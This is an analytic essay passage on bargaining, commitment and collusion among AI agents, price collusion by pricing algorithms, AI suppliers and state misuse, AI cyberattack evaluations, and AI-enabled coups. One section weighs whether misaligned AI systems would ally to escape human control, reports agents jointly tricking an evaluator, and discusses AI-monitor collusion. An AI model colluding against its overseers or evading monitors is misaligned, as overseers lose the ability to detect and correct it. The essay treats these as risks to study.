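An agent could let others inspect how it works. However, developers have made AI more capable mainly by training larger models, and their understanding of how these models reason has improved little, so advanced agents may be as opaque to each other as people are. They could even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because people share an evolutionary history, while AI systems from different developers may have little in common. An agent could rebuild itself to be easier to inspect, but others would have to check that it had not first set up something elsewhere that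 would let it cheat.

An arbitrator far more capable than the agents might be able to judge whether they meant what they promised. Leskelä doubts that this would be easy, because researchers still understand little about how even a worm's 302 neurons produce its behaviour. The arbitrator might also cost more than the deals are worth. Agents could instead vouch for one another. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, B can vouch for C to A. But each added link makes the chain less reliable, so if each link is 90% reliable, a chain of five links is 59% reliable.

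Reputation keeps agents honest while they expect to keep dealing with each other. This fails when the stakes keep rising, because an agent that plans to cheat over the largest prize has good reason to be honest until then.

Leskelä does find one reason for optimism. Promises will be easier to make credible than threats if an agent can prove its intentions only through a process that takes considerable effort and requires the other side to take part. Someone who expects to gain from a promise will help to verify it, but the target of a threat can refuse to take part. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because they can carry out a threat without the target's help and are too crude for complicated trade agreements.

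### Two ideas of a fair split

Suppose now that A and B know everything relevant and that a court will enforce any deal. They can divide 100 if they agree on the split. A insists on an equal split, 50 each. B contributed 70% of the resources and insists on dividing by contribution, which would give it 70. Their demands add up to 120, so they reach no deal and both get nothing.

A and B would each do better to give way than to get nothing, but each may expect the other to give way first. A can have 30 for certain or hold out for 50, so holding out is worthwhile only if A thinks B is more than 60% likely to give way. B can have 50 for certain or hold out for 70, so holding out is worthwhile only if B thinks A is more than 71% likely to give way. If A puts the chance at 65% and B puts it at 75%, both hold out and get nothing.

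Clifton calls this an equilibrium selection problem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both splits are equilibria here, because the best response to an agent that will never change its demand is to accept what is left. The two agents may therefore each be following a sensible strategy, but from different equilibria.

Training may not reveal that two groups of AI agents have incompatible standards of fairness. Two companies could each train a population of agents until its members treat one another fairly and have no reason to change. If one population has settled on equal splits and the other on splits by contribution, the conflict appears only when agents from the two populations meet, so testing either company's agents alone would not detect it. Clifton proposes that principals agree on a standard of fairness before they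 deploy their agents, or at least on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous disputes. If the principals are rival governments, they would then have to settle some of the disagreement themselves.

An agent can also discourage exaggerated claims without rejecting every unequal offer. If B demands 70 out of 100 and A accepts 70% of the time, B expects 49, slightly less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. B therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its claim, but if it sincerely believes in its own rule for dividing the total, the two still reach a deal seven times out of ten.

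### Racing to commit first

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are bargaining over how to divide 100 units. If A could bind itself to accept nothing less than 90 before B made any demand, B's best response would be to take 10. B could do the same to A. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by consequences may therefore want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too early can be disastrous. If both commit to 90 before either sees what the other has done, they cannot reach a deal. But waiting to learn more about the other side is also risky, because the other side may commit first.

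A mandatory waiting period before commitments become binding could help, because each agent could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so some of the contest would take place during the waiting period instead.

The forum essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that superintelligent systems would avoid such races. In April 2025 its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw, but it still offered a way to stop a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. That might help if two systems demand 50 and 70 out of a total of 100, which is 20 too much, but it may not help if both demand 90, which is 80 too much.

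### Agents that read each other's code

The most developed remedy lets each agent read the other's program before either acts, so each can make its behaviour depend on what the other's program will do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of a conditional commitment to Schelling in 1956.

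In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both attack, and a lone attacker gets 4. Suppose each state submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both then hold back and get 3 each. If one state submits a different program, the other attacks it, so the first gets at most 2. Peace is therefore stable even in a single round, which is impossible without the programs.

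This program is fragile because a harmless difference in how two teams write the same rule leads to war. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a sturdier program called DupocBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and attacks if it finds none. No program can exploit DupocBot, since it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate in return.

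Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, as Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can also prove the statement. "DupocBot cooperates" is such a statement because DupocBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds the proof. Duclaux and colleagues have now written this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

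### Where code-reading fails

Program equilibrium makes good outcomes stable but doesn't determine which one the parties reach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. If they agree on slot 1, their principals get payoffs of 3 and 1. Slot 2 gives 1 and 3, slot 3 gives 1 and 1, and disagreement gives both nothing. Each assistant thinks the other's program will probably yield to one that never compromises, so each submits a program that always demands its own favourite slot, and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't prevent the failure because both ignore what they read.

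DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. The programs first work out the default outcome. If it would be wasteful and both programs select the same improvement, they switch to it. In this example, they could meet in slot 3. If agents don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate, each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

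If the only efficient outcomes in the earlier dispute are an equal split and a split of 30 to A and 70 to B, this guarantees A 30 and B 50. The agents then waste at most 20 instead of 100. But if every division of the 100 is possible, including all of it for one side, each agent is guaranteed nothing.

Binding joint commitments do not remove the problem either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two sides may reject every compromise because they disagree about how a contest between them would turn out. If A expects to win 50 and B expects 70, no split of a total below 120 satisfies both. They propose improving every possible result of the contest while leaving the contest unchanged, so the sides never have to agree on who would have won.

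One of their methods is to sell a contract to an outsider. Suppose A and B promise to complete the deal whatever happens, and to hand the outsider all 100 if their demands clash. An outsider who thinks a clash is 40% likely might pay 40 in advance for this promise, and A and B split the money equally. They now bargain as before, but each has 20 more in every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such arrangements exist for almost any game in which the players' total payoff can vary. But the outsider would need to trust the agents not to take the money and then quietly avoid a clash.

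All these schemes assume that agents can verify commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their source code. A neural network's relevant code is a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably predict behaviour from them. A state would also hesitate to show a rival its military AI, since inspection could reveal how to defeat it.

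### How well language models do this today

An opaque agent could instead write a short, readable program to act for it in one deal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read such programs. The researchers showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would always cooperate with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. That is impressive, but an agent that misjudges about one program in eight cannot safely rely on its reading when much is at stake.

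Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that could read one another. They told some copies to cooperate honestly, some to deceive when useful, and some only to maximize their score. The deceivers did not do much better than the others. In simulated competition where successful types spread, both honest cooperators and deceivers could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder game about collecting coins, the score-maximizers displaced both.

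*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested models that could not see each other's code in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. Most tournaments started with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones disappeared. A player got 3 points when both cooperated, 1 when both defected, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

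The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. A player who defects first against an opponent that then always defects gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round. The table compares the expected number of later rounds, ignoring a 30-round limit, with how often two models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected later rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
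|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 2% | 96% |

Cooperation makes sense in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini adapted, and its numbers grew from 2 to 16. OpenAI's model became even more cooperative, and the selection rule eliminated it even though the two models' average scores in that tournament were 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. In a final tournament that added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all three models cooperated more than 90% of the time. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that their developers have since replaced.

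Newer models still do not cooperate as people do. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of choices in Prisoner's Dilemma studies, according to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), while every model in its comparison was either far more cooperative or entirely uncooperative. The option to punish free riders usually raises people's contributions to a common fund, but it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models for which this could be compared.

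AI systems can also agree on a deal but miss one with a greater joint benefit. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated over 160 tasks and agreed easily, but Claude reached a deal close to the greatest possible joint benefit only 21% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 15%. About 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fair. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that agents asked for equal quantities of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of these rounds had poor outcomes, because the agents' projects needed different things and an unequal split would have helped both.

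Two such agents would probably settle the dispute over 100 at 50 each. They seem more likely to miss a better deal than to lose a good one by refusing to compromise, unless their principals give them conflicting instructions. But this habit may not last. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final deal. A principal who noticed this would tell its agent to open with an extreme demand, and if both principals did so, their agents would be closer to a commitment race.

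### Prices that rise without an agreement

Better cooperation between AI agents is not always good for everyone else. Researchers have measured collusion most carefully in pricing.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on collusion between pricing programs, published in 2020 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simple learning programs sold competing products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Much like players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs had learned to punish undercutting.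 When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price.

Such programs need so much practice that a company could hardly train them in a real market, but language models do not have this limitation. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The models charged more than the competitive price, again without instructions to collude. The size of the increase depended on seemingly innocent wording in the instructions, and prices were lower when these mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion because no person designed it.

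Evidence from real markets is consistent with this, though it concerns older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted one.

Laboratory experiments may still exaggerate the danger, because they often use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real companies use different models, instructions and data, and update them at different times. Having more competitors also makes collusion harder. Suppose a seller that undercuts the others takes the whole monopoly profit for one round, after which competition removes all profit. A seller that values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one will collude only if its share of the monopoly profit is at least 1 − *d*. With equal shares,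 two sellers need *d* to be at least 0.5, and ten need it to be at least 0.9.

If one seller has a *d* of 0.9 and the other 0.3, they need shares of at least 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. An equal split would fail, but shares of 0.25 and 0.75 would work. To collude, the two agents would first have to solve a bargaining problem like the one over how to divide 100, so in this case disagreements about fairness protect customers, and a reliable way to resolve them would help the sellers collude.

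### Would misaligned systems side with one another?

A more serious form of collusion would involve AI systems whose goals have diverged from those of their principals. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Thane Ruthenis argues that such systems would cooperate against people even if rival companies or states owned them.

The systems might have reason to form such an alliance even if they shared no final goal. Each might want freedom from human control, and people would stand in the way of both. They might also find it easier to deal with each other than with people, if they could exchange information quickly and verify each other's promises.

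However, each system could gain by exposing the other. Suppose a system can keep 0.2 of what it wants by staying loyal. A joint attempt to escape control has a 50% chance of success, and would give the system 0.5 of what it wants if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Joining is worth 0.25 on average, so the system joins. If the chance of success is only 30%, or if the system thinks its ally is as likely as not to cheat it afterwards, joining is worth at most 0.15 and the system stays loyal.

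The problems that make bargaining fail would also make it harder for AI systems to collude against people. The systems would have different goals, different information about the chance of success, and no court to enforce their agreement on how to divide the gains. People could give systems more reason to stay loyal by rewarding those that report others. But people have a commitment problem too, because a misaligned system may doubt that people would keep their promise once they knew its goals.

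The reply is stronger for systems from different developers than for copies of one model, because copies are likely to share goals and can more easily predict each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that people would be safer among several AI systems depends on the systems being different enough not to collude.

There is already some evidence that AI agents will cooperate against an overseer. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This shows that agents sometimes cooperate even when doing so ends their own runs, but it doesn't show that systems with rival owners and different goals would cooperate.

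In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, the more programs knew about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain and the more widely cooperative programs spread. Such cooperation is welcome between agents negotiating for two hostile states, but dangerous between an AI system and the AI system meant to monitor it, where it means that neither reports the other. A developer could limit what these two systems learn about each other while letting people inspect both.

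### Harm with no single system at fault

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could ruin humanity without any conspiracy. In its scenario, companies adopt software that manages their staff, then let it replace most managers and workers. Companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that customers have suffered, and countries with strict rules lose business to those with looser ones. By the time people realize that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually industry uses up resources that people need to live.

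Critch tells several versions of the story, which differ in whether software replaces managers or engineers first and in whether banks fail to keep up or automate themselves. They all end the same way because competitive pressure drives each one, regardless of who takes each step. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little, since another would take its place.

One objection is that the story seems to need badly aligned AI, because an AI executive that truly served its shareholders would warn them and would not use up their air and water. Critch answers that the shareholders' own representatives, the boards, would weaken shareholder control. Each board would find that regular consultation made its company too slow, and would tell the AI to act with fewer checks. Every board might wish they would all stop, but they would fail to reach an agreement. Small departures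 from what people want would then accumulate. If each decision kept 99.99% of what mattered to people, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions.

The strength of this pressure depends on the cost of looking after people. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another spends 1% of its profits on people and grows by 9.9%. After a century, the first is only about 10% larger. If the second instead spends half its profits on people and grows by 5%, the first becomes about 105 times as large. Critch's story is therefore more plausible if human supervision slows a company greatly than if people need only a small share of its output.

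Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces these contributions, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system seizes power. The effects can reinforce each other. Companies that profit without workers can lobby for rules that suit them, and a government that collects taxes from those companies depends less on citizens' consent.

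People would still own property and vote, and could use both to demand a share of the new wealth. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these rights also depend on institutions that would rely on people less and less. A government that noticed the danger early could slow automation, but its economy would then grow more slowly than its rivals' economies unless they slowed automation too.

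## How the number of AI suppliers changes what states can misuse

A government that wants to use AI for spying, hacking or surveillance often has to get it from a company, which may refuse. Having several suppliers of advanced AI can make such misuse easier or harder, depending mainly on whether the government needs one of them to cooperate or all of them.

### One willing supplier, or all of them

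Suppose each supplier independently refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and the government needs only one to agree. With one supplier, the government gets help 10% of the time. With five, the chance that all refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the government gets help 41% of the time. With ten, it gets help 65% of the time.

Now suppose the government needs every supplier to cooperate. An operation might depend on one company's model, another's data centres and a third's communications records, so any of the three could block it. If each has an independent 50% chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is 0.5³, or 12.5%. In this case, having more suppliers puts a stronger check on the government.

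Both calculations assume that suppliers decide independently, but often they will not. Developers use similar training methods, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may get past another's. The same investors may own large stakes in several companies, and one law may bind all of those companies. The table shows how the government's chance of success changes.

| How suppliers decide | Government needs one of five | Government needs all three |
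|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 12.5% |
| Alike half the time, otherwise independently | 25% | 31% |
| Always alike | 10% | 50% |
| 30% chance that a law compels them all, otherwise independently | 59% | 39% |

When suppliers always make the same decision, having many of them is equivalent to having one. This hurts a government that needs only one willing supplier and helps a government that needs every supplier to cooperate. Legally compelling suppliers to cooperate helps the government in both cases. If the Chinese Communist Party is as firmly in command as Segal argues, China's many developers may in effect be a single supplier that cannot refuse the state.

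Competition can also change how likely each supplier is to refuse. A company's refusal stops a project only if all the other suppliers refuse too. If the company thinks each of four rivals would independently refuse 90% of the time, it can expect its own refusal to stop the project 66% of the time. If it thinks they would refuse only half the time, the figure falls to 6%, and the company may decide that refusing would lose it the contract without stopping the project. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause development.

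### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested an AI supplier's ability to refuse its demands. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and on 26 February the company refused.

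President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it, according to the order quoted by Built In. This went much further than cancelling a contract, because many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the military. In March the department ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

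Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for the company in August. She found that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026), but also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" (quoted in MeriTalk). On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the other law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was weighing its options.

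### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon needed only one willing supplier for its classified systems, and it reached a deal with OpenAI on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The department had rejected Anthropic over limits close to the first two.

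The contract is looser than this list suggests. It allows the department to use the AI "for all lawful purposes". It bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out such uses regardless of the law. OpenAI argues that its other safeguards make up for this. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons, it keeps control of the filters around them, and its security-cleared staff oversee their use. The company also says the contract refers to the laws and policies of early 2026, so the department could not widen its rights by changing a policy later.

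On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics still doubt the limits will hold under existing law. OpenAI has said it would end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, which would again leave the Pentagon looking for one willing supplier.

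The case fits the first calculation, in which a government needs only one supplier, but that calculation omits the conditions suppliers can attach when they agree. A government that can choose among suppliers gets the terms of the most permissive one. OpenAI's terms were more permissive than Anthropic's, but they still imposed substantial conditions.

The designation may have mattered more than the replacement. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. A supplier that sees a rival lose its other customers for refusing will be more hesitant to refuse. If such a threat lowered each supplier's chance of refusing from 90% to 70%, a government with five suppliers would find at least one willing supplier 83% of the time instead of 41%. Doubling the number of suppliers to ten, with each still 90% likely to refuse, would raise the figure only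 to 65%. Judge Lin's distinction between choosing another vendor and punishing a critic protects the independence of all suppliers, but the appeals court's ruling makes that protection uncertain.

### States that use a model without permission

A state can also use a company's model against the company's wishes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attackers who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. The company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. If people do only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

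Outside security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic did not publish technical traces of the attack, which other defenders could have used to check its account or search their own networks. Dan Tentler, a security executive, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than ordinary users can. Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions had succeeded, and that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. People had to check its work, so the saving in labour was probably smaller than the 80% to 90% figure suggests.

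Anthropic has since described many more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and criminals that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group linked to the Russian state automated much of its phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reports that the group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. In several of the cases, teams of AI agents did most of the work while people chose the targets and read what the agents stole. In the same year that the Pentagon was removing Claude from its own systems, Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026) described an Iran-linked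 operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

Only one of these operations, a case of illicit distillation, used Anthropic's most capable models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Either way, state groups found the weaker models useful enough to keep trying.

These are also only the cases that Anthropic found among its own users. A group that Anthropic bans can open an account elsewhere, and no company can see all of an operation that moves between several suppliers. Anthropic shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities. In the earlier calculations, this sharing would make suppliers' refusals less independent, which helps prevent misuse when an attacker needs only one supplier.

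### Attack and defence when both sides have AI

The same AI that finds a flaw in a network for an attacker can help the network's owner find and fix it. The defender has the harder task, because it has to deal with every flaw and an attacker needs only one. If a network has 20 flaws that would each let an attacker in, the chance of a break-in depends on how likely attackers are to find each flaw and how likely defenders are to have fixed it first.

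| Attackers find each flaw | Defenders have already fixed it | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% | 10% |

If AI makes attackers ten times as likely to find a flaw, defenders have to cut the share of flaws they leave unfixed to a tenth, say from 50% to 5%, to be as safe as before. If they can cut it to 1%, they are much safer than they were without AI. It helps that defenders can inspect their own software before anyone else, and that trusted defenders may get the best models earlier.

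After defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a repair that breaks nothing else, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is probably that a faulty automated repair can shut down a hospital or a bank, while an attacker whose tool fails can try again.

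Software makers are fixing flaws at record rates. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that more than a thousand flaws were fixed in October 2026 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. The NCSC's evidence suggests that many organisations are not keeping up. In late November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen attackers exploit with AI were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

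The effect on the number of attacks is less clear. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both can be true if attackers were using AI for operations they would otherwise have done by hand. The attackers mostly used software that security testers had built to check their clients' defences, combined with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI says that both state-sponsored groups and criminals use it. These programs are easy to detect because they try so many things at once, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

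### A test on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how fast AI models are improving at cyberattacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. It worked with a security company, had the NCSC review the design, and deliberately did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

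| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models did original research. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Twelve successes out of twelve leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra would usually succeed under the same conditions, but they do not prove that it always would. A model with a true success rate of 78% would match that result about one time in twenty.

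Those conditions favoured the attacker, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for and responding to intruders. Alert defenders might have stopped an attack that took 15 hours. One of the usual Windows defences was also off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest fixes, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

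But many real networks are older, messier and less carefully protected than Zero Energy. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems by mistake during security tests, mostly by basic means. Irregular, the security company behind *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also tested that model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Such models can therefore probably break into an ordinary company or ministry, though the best-defended military systems may still be out of reach.

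At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. A state could easily afford that, so the main limit is access to a model of this quality without its safeguards. A state could steal the model, find a way around its safeguards, or persuade or compel the developer to remove them. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models with the safeguards removed. If a government with its own developers obtained such a model, it would have a powerful tool for the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on, and its rivals would have more reason to fear for their own AI projects.

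### Models that cannot refuse

A state may not need the best model to misuse AI. The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and at first only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap added software for running the other models then closed the gap. If this holds more widely, the leading developer achieves little by refusing to supply a state, because many weaker suppliers can take its place.

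Open-weight models make it even easier for a state to get help, because nobody has to agree to supply them. A state can run one on its own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor its use, ban a user or withdraw the model. The state can also undo much of the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In the earlier calculations, an open-weight model therefore counts as a supplier with almost no chance of refusing. If a state needs only one supplier and an open-weight model is good enough, the state's chance of getting help is close to 100%, however many companies refuse. If a state would otherwise need every supplier, the model can also replace one that refuses, unless the state needs that supplier for its data or computing power.

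Refusals by closed developers matter mainly for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The two open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are both Chinese, and their safeguards barely hindered the tests. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with closed models of similar ability. However, V4-Pro fell further behind on these long attacks than on short tasks.

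If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open-weight model able to break into a network like Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent jumps in ability, and export controls on chips could lengthen the lag. Defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities found by the best closed models, but only if they have access to those models and the staff to install the patches.

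The same features make open-weight models attractive for legitimate uses. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. A small state can use one to defend its networks without depending on a foreign developer that might cut it off, or on that developer's government. A government that expects suppliers to refuse its demands, or has just seen one do so, also has a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. The Pentagon could do this as easily as any of its rivals, and no company could in practice enforce its list of prohibited uses against it.

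## AI in authoritarian rule and seizures of power

A government that can run an AI model without a company's permission still needs people to act on what the model produces. Even dictators rely on others to stay in power, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an order, delay it or warn its victims. If AI systems did their work, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate.

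### When people refuse

In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government. The KGB's Alpha unit did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and had not followed it. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law.

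Soldiers' refusal to obey orders does not always prevent repression. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him, and his army took part in the crackdown under other officers.

If an illegal order has to pass through 20 officers, each 95% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is 36%. If obedient AI systems replaced 15 of the officers, leaving five, the chance would rise to 77%. The order would also be easier to keep secret. These percentages hold only if officers decide independently. In practice, one refusal can encourage others, and rulers try to promote people who will obey.

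Soldiers and officials can also do harm by refusing orders. Armies have disobeyed and overthrown many elected governments, and corrupt officials can block reforms that voters want. An AI system that reliably followed the law could make such abuses harder, so the effect of using AI in these roles depends heavily on whether it obeys the law or the person in charge.

### Surveillance

East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 and had more than 170,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. If every East German had sent 20 text messages a day, and an officer could read 5,000 a day, reading them all would have taken 64,000 officers. A language model could process the same messages for about $1,600 a day, assuming 50 tokens (word fragments) per message and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The police would still need people to act on the results and access to the messages,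 which encryption can prevent.

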